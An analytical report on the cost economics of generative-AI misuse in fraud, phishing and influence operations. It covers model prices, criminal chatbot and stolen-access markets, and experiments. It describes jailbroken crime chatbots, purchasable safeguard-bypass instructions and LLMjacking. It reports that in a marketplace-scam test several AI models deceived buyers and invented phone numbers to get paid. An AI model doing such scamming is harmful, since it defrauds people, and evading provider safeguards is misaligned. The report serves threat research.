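# Misuse Uplift per Dollar: Which Generative AI Capabilities Most Cheapen Harm, and What Safeguards Should Follow

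## What does it mean to judge misuse by its cost?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, speech, images or video on request. Each kind of output is a modality. Actions are a fifth modality, carried out by agents, which are AI systems that complete tasks over many steps with software tools and little human direction. People use all five for ordinary work, and criminals, propagandists and spies use them too. *Small models, big threats* (2026), a study of what attackers can do with modest computing power, pairs several modalities with a crime. Attackers can use text for business email compromise, posing as a trusted contact to obtain a payment. They can use synthetic nude images for sextortion, threatening to publish them unless the victim pays. They can also use cloned voices to leave distressed voicemails asking a victim's friends and family for money.

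Judging misuse by its cost means comparing how much harm an attacker's budget buys with AI to how much it bought before. The comparison is useful because all of these crimes predate generative AI, so the fact that they happen tells us little about what the technology has changed. The approach suits fraud best, because the attacker's costs and the victims' losses are both measured in money. It works less well when the attacker wants to sway an election or humiliate one person, though those attackers also spend money and time.

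### The stages of an operation

A scam, a propaganda campaign and a network break-in have different aims but require much of the same work. In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) describe all three with one chain of ten phases, from acquiring email addresses and offices to surviving exposure. They put acquisition first because an operator can hardly research targets on social media without an account. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article on the economics of attacks, divides a profit-seeking attacker's work into only three steps: choosing whom to attack, succeeding, and turning the access into money. For comparing costs, six stages give about the right level of detail.

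- **Choosing targets.** One investment-scam network in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) often went after American men in their 40s with medical jobs, and approached them by replying to their posts about golf.
- **Making content:** the emails, posts, pictures, recordings or malicious code.
- **Holding conversations** with people who respond, sometimes for weeks.
- **Obtaining accounts and infrastructure,** such as phone numbers, web domains, servers and fake profiles.
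- **Delivery:** putting the content in front of the target, by email, advertisement, call or intrusion.
- **Turning success into money or influence.**

The order of the stages varies, and many operations skip one. AI sometimes played only a small part, as in PeaceData, a fake news site that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2020. Its operators used AI-generated faces for their invented editors. They also registered websites, opened a PayPal account, acquired fake followers, recruited and paid freelance writers, and placed links in political Facebook groups. By 2026, AI use had spread to more stages. One influence operation in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) used ChatGPT to write posts, write code for logging in to many accounts, tidy lists of usernames and polish the staff's work reports.

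### Uplift per dollar

The baseline is the same operation without generative AI, and uplift is how much more harm the actor achieves with it. (Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) breaks uplift down into speed, scale and depth.) Uplift per dollar adds the attacker's spending:

uplift per dollar = (harm with AI ÷ cost with AI) ÷ (harm without AI ÷ cost without AI)

An uplift per dollar of 1 means that AI has not changed how much harm a dollar does, and a value of 2 means that each dollar does twice as much. The figure can rise because the same harm costs less or because the same money does more harm. Harm with and without AI must be measured in the same unit, such as dollars stolen or accounts taken over.

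Uplift per dollar also has to count the cost of the whole operation. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for secrets that a thief could sell. A conventional scanner cost $1.50 and found slightly more than 300 passwords. A language model found more than 600, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. Counting only the search, the scanner finds about 200 passwords per dollar and the model at most about 10, so uplift per dollar is far below 1. But a thief has to break in before searching. Suppose, for illustration, that the break-in costs $1,000. The model then adds less than a tenth to the total cost and doubles the number of passwords found, so uplift per dollar is between 1.8 and 1.9.

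### Why a cheaper output is not a cheaper operation

Unit cost is the price of one output, such as a message, a minute of speech, or an image. A hundredfold fall in the price of an image does not mean a hundredfold fall in the cost of a crime, but people may confuse the two because unit cost falls the most and is the easiest to look up.

Let a stage account for a share s of the total baseline cost C. The attacker spends sC on it. If the stage becomes k times cheaper, the attacker spends sC/k instead and saves sC(1 − 1/k). As a fraction of the whole, then, total cost falls by

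s(1 − 1/k).

The following three operations are illustrative, with round numbers and no particular crime behind them. The last column assumes that harm stays the same.

| Operation | Cost share (s) | Times cheaper (k) | Fall in total cost | Uplift per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content is a minor expense | 10% | 100 | 9.9% | 1.11 |
| Conversation is the main expense | 60% | 10 | 54% | 2.17 |
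| The image is the only expense | 100% | 100 | 99% | 100 |

In the first row, an operator with a $1,000 budget used to spend $100 on content and now spends $1, which brings the total down to $901. Even free content would leave it at $900, because improving a stage can't save more than that stage cost. The second row has a smaller technical improvement but a much larger effect. The case in the third row is rare among organised crimes, but someone who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate and sends it from a phone they already have comes close to it.

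Repeated improvements to the same stage also save less each time. Once conversation in the second row is ten times cheaper, it makes up only 13 percent of the remaining cost, and the other stages become the bottleneck. Another tenfold improvement in conversation would cut the new total by about 12 percent.

Real figures for how an attack's cost divides among its phases are scarce. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) asked ten offensive-security experts at Google to estimate, phase by phase, the resources needed to repeat thirteen famous attacks without AI. Preparing the malicious tools took 36 percent of resources on average, and reconnaissance took 19 percent. If AI made the tools free and changed nothing else, uplift per dollar would be about 1.6. These figures are rough because one or two experts estimated the resources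 for each attack, and all the attacks were exceptional. The conversion into dollars also valued labour at a salary of $500,000, which overstates the cost of labour-heavy phases for any gang that pays less.

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated that a short propaganda post costs about 44 cents from a human writer and one cent from a model. If a person checks each post before it is published, the saving on content falls to at most 70 percent. Musser also warns that some operations may spend less on content than on fake accounts and distribution. Estimates of computing cost can also leave out whole stages of an operation. For example, the email-fraud simulation in *Small models, big threats* assumes the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts.

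### When a target is worth attacking

A fall in cost does more than fatten the margins of existing criminals. It changes whom they bother to attack. For an attacker who wants money, a target is worth an attempt when

conversion rate × take > cost of the attempt.

The conversion rate is the share of people approached who end up paying, complying or losing control of an account. The take is what the attacker gains from each success. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* states the general condition that the average gain must exceed the cost, where the average includes all the failures and the cost includes finding victims and cashing out.

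Suppose an attempt costs $5 of someone's working time and one person in 200 pays. The attacker needs more than $1,000 from each payer to profit, and will leave poorer people alone. If an attempt costs five cents, the attacker needs only a little over $10 from each payer at the same success rate. An attacker who still targets people who can pay $1,000 can profit if just over one in 20,000 pays. The lower cost therefore makes poorer people worth targeting and lets less skilled attackers profit.

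Before generative AI, security economists used this reasoning to explain why most careless internet users came to no harm. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but, as *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out, learning the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Attackers could send everyone the same spam at almost no cost per person, or they could put effort into individuals. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who target individuals reach so few people that they can profit only from targets of above-average value. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to weaken this trade-off by making individual attention cheap. Attackers have mostly ignored software with few users for a similar reason. A program with 10,000 users costs less to break into than one with 10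 million, but not a thousand times less.

Cheaper attempts also make it easier to select targets. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. By the formula in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the attacker must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else, which is very hard. If attempts become 100 times cheaper, the attacker needs only one success in 2,000, and the trait needs to be only five times as common among good targets.

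All of this assumes that the whole attempt gets cheaper, including cashing out. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so password thieves have needed money mules, people who receive stolen funds and forward them in an irreversible form. A mule lasts for one or two transfers. The article identifies mule recruitment as the real limit on the password-stealing business, and free phishing emails would not raise that limit. Cryptocurrency has probably eased it since then, at least where the victim can be persuaded to send the payment.

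### Realism, skill and time

Realism is how hard it is for a person or machine to tell an output from a genuine recording, a genuine image or human writing. Realism and cost can change independently, though they are easy to confuse because both have improved together. A cloned voice could become flawless at the same price, and a crude text message could become almost free without becoming more convincing. In the entry condition, realism acts mainly through the conversion rate, which it raises only if targets would otherwise have noticed flaws and cared about them.

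Money is also an imperfect stand-in for skill and time. Carlini and colleagues treat time and money as exchangeable but admit this is a simplification. Rodriguez and colleagues list time, effort, knowledge and scalability as separate costs. An intelligence service already has experts, so it mostly gains time. A novice who could not have mounted the attack without AI has a baseline harm of zero, so the ratio is undefined. The fairer baseline for that novice is what criminals already sell: ready-made scripts, rented networks of hijacked computers, and services that run the attack for a fee.

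Whether AI has enabled novices to commit cybercrime is contested. Anthropic describes a lone political hacker and several unconnected criminals who each sustained campaigns against many victims. It judges that this work would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found little sign of a lower skill barrier. Low-skilled users got less from AI coding tools than from old scripts, and most of those who benefited were already competent. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic selected striking cases that ran up to August 2026, while Hughes and colleagues published in March and deliberately excluded states and serious organised crime. Forum posts may also miss newcomers who ask a chatbot for help instead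 of a forum. Still, the forum study is the broader evidence on ordinary cybercrime, which is a reason to be cautious about generalising from Anthropic's cases.

### Where the numbers come from

Attackers do not publish their accounts, so every estimate of their costs is indirect.

Threat-intelligence reports, in which a company or agency describes malicious activity it has observed, are the evidence closest to real operations. They can show which stages an attacker handed to AI and sometimes how long the work took, but they are a poor guide to how often misuse occurs. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Each company also sees mainly its own service, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different points in their work. Someone who runs an open-weight model, which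 anyone can download, on a private machine may never appear in a developer's records.

How closely a listed price matches what buyers actually pay depends on the seller. An AI company's published rate is close to what a customer pays, but an underground advertisement is only an offer. Herley and Florêncio, in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, cite a seller who wanted less than $500 for 40,000 financial accounts with a face value of $10 million. They doubt that anyone able to empty such accounts would sell at that price, and they note that these markets have many "rippers", who take payment and deliver nothing. Their evidence on spam also suggests that advertised prices can be unreliable. Researchers who infiltrated a spam network found that 350 million emails brought in $2,731.88. At the $80 per million that spammers reportedly charged, sending those emails would have cost $28,000.

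Unlike reports and prices, experiments compare results with and without AI under the same conditions. However, they seldom include real victims or steps such as money laundering. Hughes and colleagues call laboratory simulations a poor guide to what criminals will adopt, since experienced researchers in a well-equipped laboratory can do things that criminals cannot. This is a strong objection to predictions of adoption, but a weaker one to a comparison of two messages sent to the same kind of participant, because the artificial setting affects both. Where no measurements exist, modellers use expert estimates, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) do in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

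Victims' own accounts err in both directions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites FBI figures showing that about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $632 million. A mention does not show that the fraud succeeded because of AI, and the count leaves out everyone who never complained or never noticed. Loss surveys tend to run high because, as *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* explains, nobody can report a loss below zero to offset someone else's wild exaggeration.

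Many of the most quoted totals come from security vendors, which have products to sell and therefore a reason to present a few experiments as a widespread trend. The antivirus company Symantec added up the asking prices of all the stolen card numbers it had seen on offer and got $163 million, but it put their potential worth at $5.3 billion. Herley and Florêncio considered even asking prices an unsound basis for estimating the market's size.

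## What does a dollar buy in each modality, and who pays the list price?

AI companies sell text by the token, a fragment that averages about three-quarters of an English word, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens the customer sends. In October 2026 a million written tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, cost 50 cents from OpenAI's cheap model GPT-6 Luna, according to CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* (2026), which took the rate from OpenAI's own page. ModelIndex's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the November price of the same amount from GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's frontier (most capable) model, as $40, which is 80 times as much.

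The table below converts such prices into what one dollar buys. The last column shows what a dollar buys from a person, assuming a wage of $15 an hour, 1,000 words written per hour and two hours per picture. These are round numbers, not survey data.

| Product | List price | One dollar buys | One dollar of human work buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, cheap model | $0.50 per million tokens written | 1.5 million words | 67 words |
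| Text, frontier model | $40 per million tokens written | 19,000 words | 67 words |
| Image | $30 per million image tokens | 33 pictures, at 1,000 tokens each | a thirtieth of a picture |
| Cloned voice | under $10 a month | at least three days of access | four minutes of speech |
| Agent task, cheap model | about 6 cents | 16 tasks | four minutes of work |
| Agent task, frontier model | about $4.32 | a quarter of a task | four minutes of work |

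The text rows are the most reliable. The image rate comes from an unofficial price list, token-plan.pages.dev, and the number of tokens per picture is an assumption, since it varies with size and quality. The voice price is an estimate for off-the-shelf cloning services from *Weaponized AI*, by the security company Group-IB.

The agent rows assume an invented but plausible task that involves reading two million tokens, 90% of them repeated, and writing 50,000. Most of the reading is repeated because an agent resends its whole history to the model at each step. OpenAI discounts repeated input heavily, charging $0.40 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra instead of $8. On that model, the repeated reading costs $0.72, the new reading $1.60 and the writing $2.00, for a total of $4.32. GPT-6 Luna would read and write the same number of tokens for about six cents, but this saves money only if it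 completes the task.

Live conversation and video are missing from the table. OpenAI's live voice model, GPT-Realtime-2, has separate rates for text, audio and images, so the cost of a minute depends on how much each side talks. The nearest figure for video is the $10 to $50 that criminals charge for a finished fake photo or clip, which includes their labour.

At these prices, a dollar buys more than 20,000 times as many words from the cheap model as from a person, and about 280 times as many from the frontier model. Halving the assumed wage would only halve those ratios. For agents, the comparison depends on how long a person would have needed for the same task. The $4.32 task costs as much as about 17 minutes of work at $15 an hour, or about one minute of work by the kind of expert Rodriguez and colleagues valued at $500,000 a year.

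The choice of model makes little difference to how much a propagandist saves by automating short messages. GPT-6.2 Astra would write a 50-token post from a 200-token instruction for about a third of a cent, and GPT-6 Luna would write some 22,000 such posts for a dollar. Musser's estimate for a human writer was 44 cents a post. Switching from the human to Astra saves 99 percent of that cost, and switching from Astra to Luna saves less than another 1 percent of it. Propagandists therefore have much less to gain from further cuts in text prices than someone running thousands of agent tasks, who could save a great deal.

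### How fast prices fall

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that pace, work that costs a dollar today will cost under eight cents in a year. The cost of some scores has fallen much faster. In January 2025, a model that could answer 75 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Within 18 months, that had fallen to 0.04 cents.

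The estimate holds performance fixed, so it describes the savings of a buyer who is content with last year's quality, which is enough for most scam emails. A buyer who always wants the best model has seen prices rise and then partly fall. The site token-plan.pages.dev lists GPT-5.5, which it labels a flagship, at $30 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists the newer GPT-6 Astra at $50, and its successor costs a fifth less. Prices further down the range have fallen more steadily. OpenAI charges $10 for GPT-6 Sol, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $20.

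Even token prices can be misleading, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. The cost of a finished task can therefore fall faster than token prices, or rise if customers give the model longer tasks.

Epoch's figure should not be applied to voice, images or video. An equivalent estimate for those would have to hold realism constant by asking listeners and viewers the same questions every year. Group-IB's prices are a single snapshot, so they cannot show a trend. The company also counted the usernames advertising deepfake services for defeating identity checks. It found 7 in 2022, 15 in 2023 and 50 in 2024, and projected 76 for 2025. More sellers would normally push prices down, but one seller can use several usernames, and a count of usernames does not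 show what sellers charge.

### What criminals charge

Criminals can buy AI products made for them. Group-IB compiled these prices from underground forums and chat channels, and describes them as representative.

| Offer | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| Chatbot without safeguards | $30–$200 a month |
| Instructions for getting around a mainstream chatbot's safeguards | $30 once |
| Fake photo or video made to order | $10–$50 |
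| Live face-swapping tool | $1,000–$10,000 |
| Voice platform for scam calls | $1,000–$3,000 |
| Synthetic identity kit (photos, documents) | $5–$15 |
| Bulk email tool that varies its messages to pass spam filters | $50–$1,000 |

These are all asking prices, and Group-IB lists the cheapest chatbot at $30 in one place and $50 in another. It knows of at least three active sellers of such chatbots and thinks they probably have more than 1,000 customers. It tested one of the chatbots, Nytheon AI, and confirmed that it lacked ethical restrictions.

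Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) gives a more sceptical account of what the buyer gets. Rapid7 found that most such products are jailbroken commercial services or adapted open-weight models under a new name, rather than new models. Products now sold as WormGPT, for instance, share no code with the original, which its creator closed in 2023. Some smaller services are scams, and prices move with police takedowns and rebranding. Rapid7 is another security company, but this finding makes the threat look less exotic, so commercial interest does not obviously explain it.

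A crime chatbot also provides little computing for its price. Thirty dollars would buy 60 million output tokens from GPT-6 Luna, or about 45 million words. The subscriber is paying for a model that does not refuse requests and a seller who does not ask for identification.

Voice has a similar gap. A cloning service costs less than $10 a month, while a criminal calling platform costs at least $1,000. The platform adds internet telephony, scripts and software for managing staff. In one operation that Group-IB uncovered in June 2025, the software also transcribed calls live and suggested replies to the human caller. The cloned voice is therefore a minor part of what these customers pay for. Live face-swapping costs even more, and Haotian AI, one of the sellers, charges according to how much support the customer wants.

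### The market in other people's access

Many attackers use free tools or stolen access to ordinary AI services instead of paying list price or using crime chatbots. Rapid7 found that these options often remain the default at the cheap end of the market.

*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), from the identity-security company Okta, is the best first-hand account of the resale trade. It describes two sources of supply. The first is theft. Thieves take over real accounts, usually with malware that copies the session tokens keeping a user logged in, and steal API keys, which let a program use a model and identify the account to bill. The second is free credits, which other sellers collect under false identities and pool. One service, Poison Claude, gathered $100 promotional credits from Amazon's cloud business and used them to sell access to Anthropic's models. A configuration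 error by its operators revealed nearly 900 active users.

The free-credit trade extends beyond text. In one month, Okta observed over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up with one AI video company from 251 internet addresses, evidently by people who thought a free trial was worth faking an identity for.

Discounts vary widely. Kirk found access at 70 to 90 percent below standard subscription prices. Techzine's *Google* cites an earlier campaign whose operators resold access at 40 to 60 percent below retail. The largest discount, up to 97 percent, comes from an interview with John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, summarised in 龙玥 (Long Yue)'s *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*. Some of those sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the account. At the cheapest end of the market, the security company eSentire found an advertisement for shared use of someone's ChatGPT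 Plus account at $6.99 a month or $34.99 a year.

A stolen API key can cost its owner far more than a stolen subscription, because the provider charges for every request. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes such thefts from companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. In several cases, the intruders switched on an AI service the victim had never used. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day at some companies. One attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours.

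The trade has also begun to specialise. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that some people break in while others run "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool stolen keys and sell access to subscribers. One such service, Jet Night, offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. Google linked it to nearly $1 million in charges at one company. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, a security engineer's close reading of the report, notes that Google "believes" the service runs on stolen keys, which is weaker than proof. The price supports that belief, because $60 buys only 1.5 million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra at the official rate, and a seller who paid that rate would lose money on every heavy user.

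### Why stolen accounts became dearer while AI became cheaper

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported rising demand for stolen AI accounts. Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026) reports that average marketplace prices had more than doubled during the year and that buyers particularly wanted Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin. The price rise seems to contradict both the falling costs Epoch reports and the resellers' discounts.

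Stolen access can rise in price and still sell at a steep discount. Suppose a provider charges $200 a month for a subscription, and a thief sells a stolen login for $20 in January and $45 in September. The login's price has more than doubled, but the buyer still pays less than a quarter of the retail price.

Epoch's figure and Google's also describe different goods. Epoch measures the cost of a fixed level of performance, while a stolen account usually gives access to the provider's best current model. If that model improves, the account can do more for a criminal even if the subscription price stays the same. Agents add to this effect because they use so many tokens. If the price of a token halves but a typical job uses ten times as many, the job costs five times as much, and having someone else pay for it becomes more valuable.

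Some people cannot buy at the official price. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not offer their leading models to users in China, and Kirk thinks it highly probable that people there use the grey market to get around this. Criminals who expect a ban, or who do not want their name on the account, are in a similar position. A cut in the official price does not help either group. The later discussion of safeguards covers how far bans and identity checks raise what they pay.

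Supply is limited too, because stolen sessions expire. Okta found 561 login tokens for Anthropic's services in data from 5,871 infected computers, released on 2 August 2026, but only 164 were still valid. Demand may also have grown sharply. Kasada, which sells protection against bots, reported that sales of paid AI accounts on the marketplaces it monitors rose from six a day to 3,845 in the first quarter of 2026, while supply stayed almost flat. This 640-fold rise probably overstates the growth in criminals' demand, because one large new seller, or a change in what Kasada could see, might account for much of it. The direction agrees with Google's finding.

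Google's average could also have risen because the mix of accounts changed, even if no single product became more expensive. For example, thieves might have sold mostly basic chatbot logins in January and mostly professional coding accounts by September. The demand for Cursor Pro and Devin makes this plausible. The doubling is good evidence that criminals now spend more per account, but weaker evidence that the same account costs twice as much.

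### What an attacker really pays

Some attackers pay nothing. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* reports that most major providers have permanent free tiers that require only a disposable email address, and that one person can register for many of them. Techzine describes a Chinese state-linked group that runs open-weight models on computers it has broken into, which avoids both the bill and the provider's monitoring.

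Uplift per dollar counts only the attacker's own costs. A Jet Night subscriber pays $60, however much computing is billed to the victim whose keys were stolen. The victim's bill belongs in the numerator as harm, which the attacker causes before any scam or intrusion begins.

The discount from stolen access matters most to attackers who use agents, at least until the provider revokes the key. An operator who publishes 10,000 short posts with GPT-6 Luna owes OpenAI about 45 cents, so stealing access would hardly be worth the effort. A group that runs 500 of the frontier agent tasks described above in a month owes $2,160. A $60 subscription would cut that by 97 percent if it really covered all 500 tasks.

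## How much does automated conversation cut the cost of fraud?

Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but answering the people who reply takes work. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this difference to explain why advance-fee scammers so often mention Nigeria when they ask victims to pay to release a fortune that doesn't exist. On one website that catalogues these emails, 51 percent named Nigeria as the source of the money, and 34 percent named another West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with this fraud, so a scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would name somewhere else.

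Herley's explanation is that most replies lose the scammer money. Someone who corresponds for a week and then becomes suspicious has used up a week of the scammer's labour. An absurd email puts such people off replying, and those who still reply are unusually gullible. A more plausible email would attract more people who eventually pay, but also so many who don't that profit would fall.

### Who becomes worth talking to?

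Applied to a single conversation, the earlier condition for attacking a target becomes pG > (1 − p)C, where p is the person's chance of paying, G is the scammer's net gain from someone who pays, and C is the cost of talking to someone who doesn't. This rearranges to

p > C ÷ (G + C).

Suppose a scammer makes a net profit of $2,000 from each victim who pays, and each conversation costs $20 of labour. The scammer should ignore anyone whose chance of paying is below 1 in 101. If a conversation costs 20 cents, the cutoff drops to 1 in 10,001.

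The number of additional victims depends on how well the scammer can tell good prospects from bad ones. The table below applies Herley's model to a million people, of whom 1,000 would pay if approached. It assumes that the scammer, shown one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, identifies the one who would pay nine times in ten. This is the weakest of the three skill levels Herley considers. The dollar figures are invented, and conversation is the only expense.

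| | Conversation costs $20 | Conversation costs 20 cents |
|---|---|---|
| People the scammer talks to | 15,000 | 643,000 |
| People who pay | 358 | 985 |
| Spending on conversation | $302,000 | $129,000 |
| Gain from those who pay | $716,000 | $1.97 million |

Conversation has become 100 times cheaper, but uplift per dollar is only about 6 because the scammer now talks to 643,000 people instead of 15,000. Talking to the same 15,000 would have given an uplift of 100, but talking to more people is more profitable, even though most of the extra conversations lead nowhere. The number of victims rises 2.75-fold, and the scammer now finds nearly everyone who would pay. The scammer also no longer needs an off-putting email to screen out people who wouldn't pay, so Herley's model predicts more plausible approaches to a wider public.

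Cheap conversation also makes small operators less likely to run out of money before they find a victim. Herley calculates that a scammer who has $10,000, spends $20 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 60 percent chance of going broke before the first success. At 20 cents per attempt, the same budget covers 50,000 attempts, and the scammer is practically certain to find at least one victim. The scammer also learns from each success what a good prospect looks like. Herley thought rare victims were protected partly because scammers couldn't find enough of them to learn this.

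Low conversation costs also weaken one of Herley's proposed defences, which was to waste scammers' time with fake victims. A wasted conversation hardly matters if it costs a fraction of a cent. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) therefore models fake victims that instead try to get scammers to reveal their money mules' accounts.

### What human conversation costs

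The baseline for long-running scams is largely forced labour. Criminal groups are forcing at least 300,000 people from 66 countries to work in scam operations, according to UN figures in JURIST's *UN calls human trafficking for cyber-scam operations a 'wicked problem'*. Many work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an online relationship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. They interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had brought to such compounds.

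In one division of a fraud operation in Myanmar, with about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust. The rest managed the operation, extracted the money, laundered it and ran the technology. Conversation is therefore most of the work, but it may be a much smaller share of the cost because the people doing it are captives, unlike the specialists. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through its API.

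That comparison dates from 2025 at the latest, and model prices have fallen a lot since. The compounds were already using AI to make each worker more productive. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies that workers pasted into their chats.

*Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man held in a compound in Myanmar, who posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Using software built on American AI models, he targeted some 50,000 people in a month, according to records he smuggled out. No one could write that many individual approaches by hand. This is one worker's experience, but it shows that a compound can gain from AI without replacing anybody.

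### A delivery scam for half a cent

Romance scams can be profitable despite high labour costs because a single victim may lose tens of thousands of dollars. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested a scam in which each victim loses so little that paying someone to chat would use up much of the proceeds. A seller on a marketplace site offers free patio furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, or $35 now and $35 on arrival, and never delivers the furniture.

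Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, had ten commercially hosted models play the seller. Their instructions described the sales pitch without using the word "scam", and Squire used no tricks to get around safeguards. Each model also played the buyer, in four versions that differed in how much reassurance they needed. Squire ran 30 conversations for each pairing of model and buyer, or 1,200 in total. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of them (61 percent).

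In 196 conversations the seller refused to take part or warned the buyer. The table covers the other 1,004, which Squire calls "played".

| Buyer | What persuades this buyer to pay | Share of played conversations ending in payment |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | An account to send the money to | 89% |
| Progressive | Prompt delivery and terms that do not change | 87% |
| Cautious | Some reduction in risk, such as paying half now | 92% |
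| Guarded | Signs of a real, traceable person | 21% |

The cautious buyer was no harder to persuade than the credulous one, because the seller's instructions already included the split payment the cautious buyer wanted. The guarded buyer was much harder to persuade, but some models made up an identity. Kimi K3 gave this buyer an invented phone number in 16 conversations and received payment in all 16.

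The models also differed sharply. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed that the buyer could wait until delivery to pay, and took money in only 25 conversations. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM each took it in about 100. In 133 conversations across all models, the seller was paid even though it had identified a possible scam in its own reasoning or messages. A scammer needs only one willing model, so an average over ten models is a poor measure of the threat.

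Running both sides of every conversation cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. A real scammer would pay only for the seller's side, which cost less than half a cent per payment with four of the models and about 13 cents with Opus.

These costs are better evidence than the payment rates. The buyers were models, and Squire had instructed them to want the furniture and be open to paying for delivery, in prompts that also mentioned a simulation. Real shoppers might walk away far more often, and Squire does not present the rates as estimates of human behaviour. But at half a cent per conversation, one $35 payment covers 7,000 attempts, so the conversations would lose money only if fewer than one in 7,000 led to a payment.

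The experiment also left out creating accounts, posting listings and moving the money, which could easily cost more than the conversation. Gressel and colleagues found that the identity documents scammers use to set up profiles often cost $70 to $100. If a marketplace seller had to buy one for $70 and collected ten payments before the site closed the account, the identity would cost $7 per payment, 1,400 times as much as the conversation. A scam that brings in $35 per payment could still make money, but a cheaper model would add almost nothing to its profit.

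### Is a model as persuasive as a person?

Even a free model would be useless to scammers if it couldn't persuade anyone. Gressel and colleagues tested persuasion by having 22 volunteers chat with two partners over WhatsApp for seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was a language-model agent. Both partners followed an agenda drawn from scammers' playbooks and tried to build a platonic friendship.

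Making the agent pass for a person took work beyond connecting a chatbot to a phone number. The researchers added typing delays, small typos and a nightly offline period. They also gave it summaries of earlier days and a way to restart a conversation that had gone quiet.

The volunteers trusted the agent more than the human partner (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers, 46 percent did so when the agent asked and 18 percent when the human asked, or ten people and four.

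The result makes it hard to argue that models sound too unnatural for this work, especially as the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old. But it is a weak measure of how much better models are than scammers. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and they may have been less motivated than a compound worker who faces violence for missing a quota. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have preferred the agent's app. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time. And installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than sending someone your savings.

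Experiments on spear phishing, meaning deceptive messages tailored to their recipients, have had larger groups and clearer costs, but they test only the opening message and usually measure success by clicks on a link. In 2023, *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* put the cost of generating 1,000 such emails at $10, which covers only the writing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people, mostly students and others around universities, into four groups and sent them emails.

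| Email | Share who clicked | Working time charged per email |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% | 15 minutes |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 30 minutes |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% | 1 minute |
| AI, with a person checking | 56% | 4 minutes 24 seconds |

The AI emails cost about four cents each, including an automated web search for information about the recipient. Doing the same research and writing by hand took the team about 34 minutes per recipient. Heiding and colleagues estimated profits by assuming that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a payoff of $136. For a phisher whose time is worth the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, they estimated that AI emails would earn about $95 an hour, while the experts' emails would lose $2 an hour.

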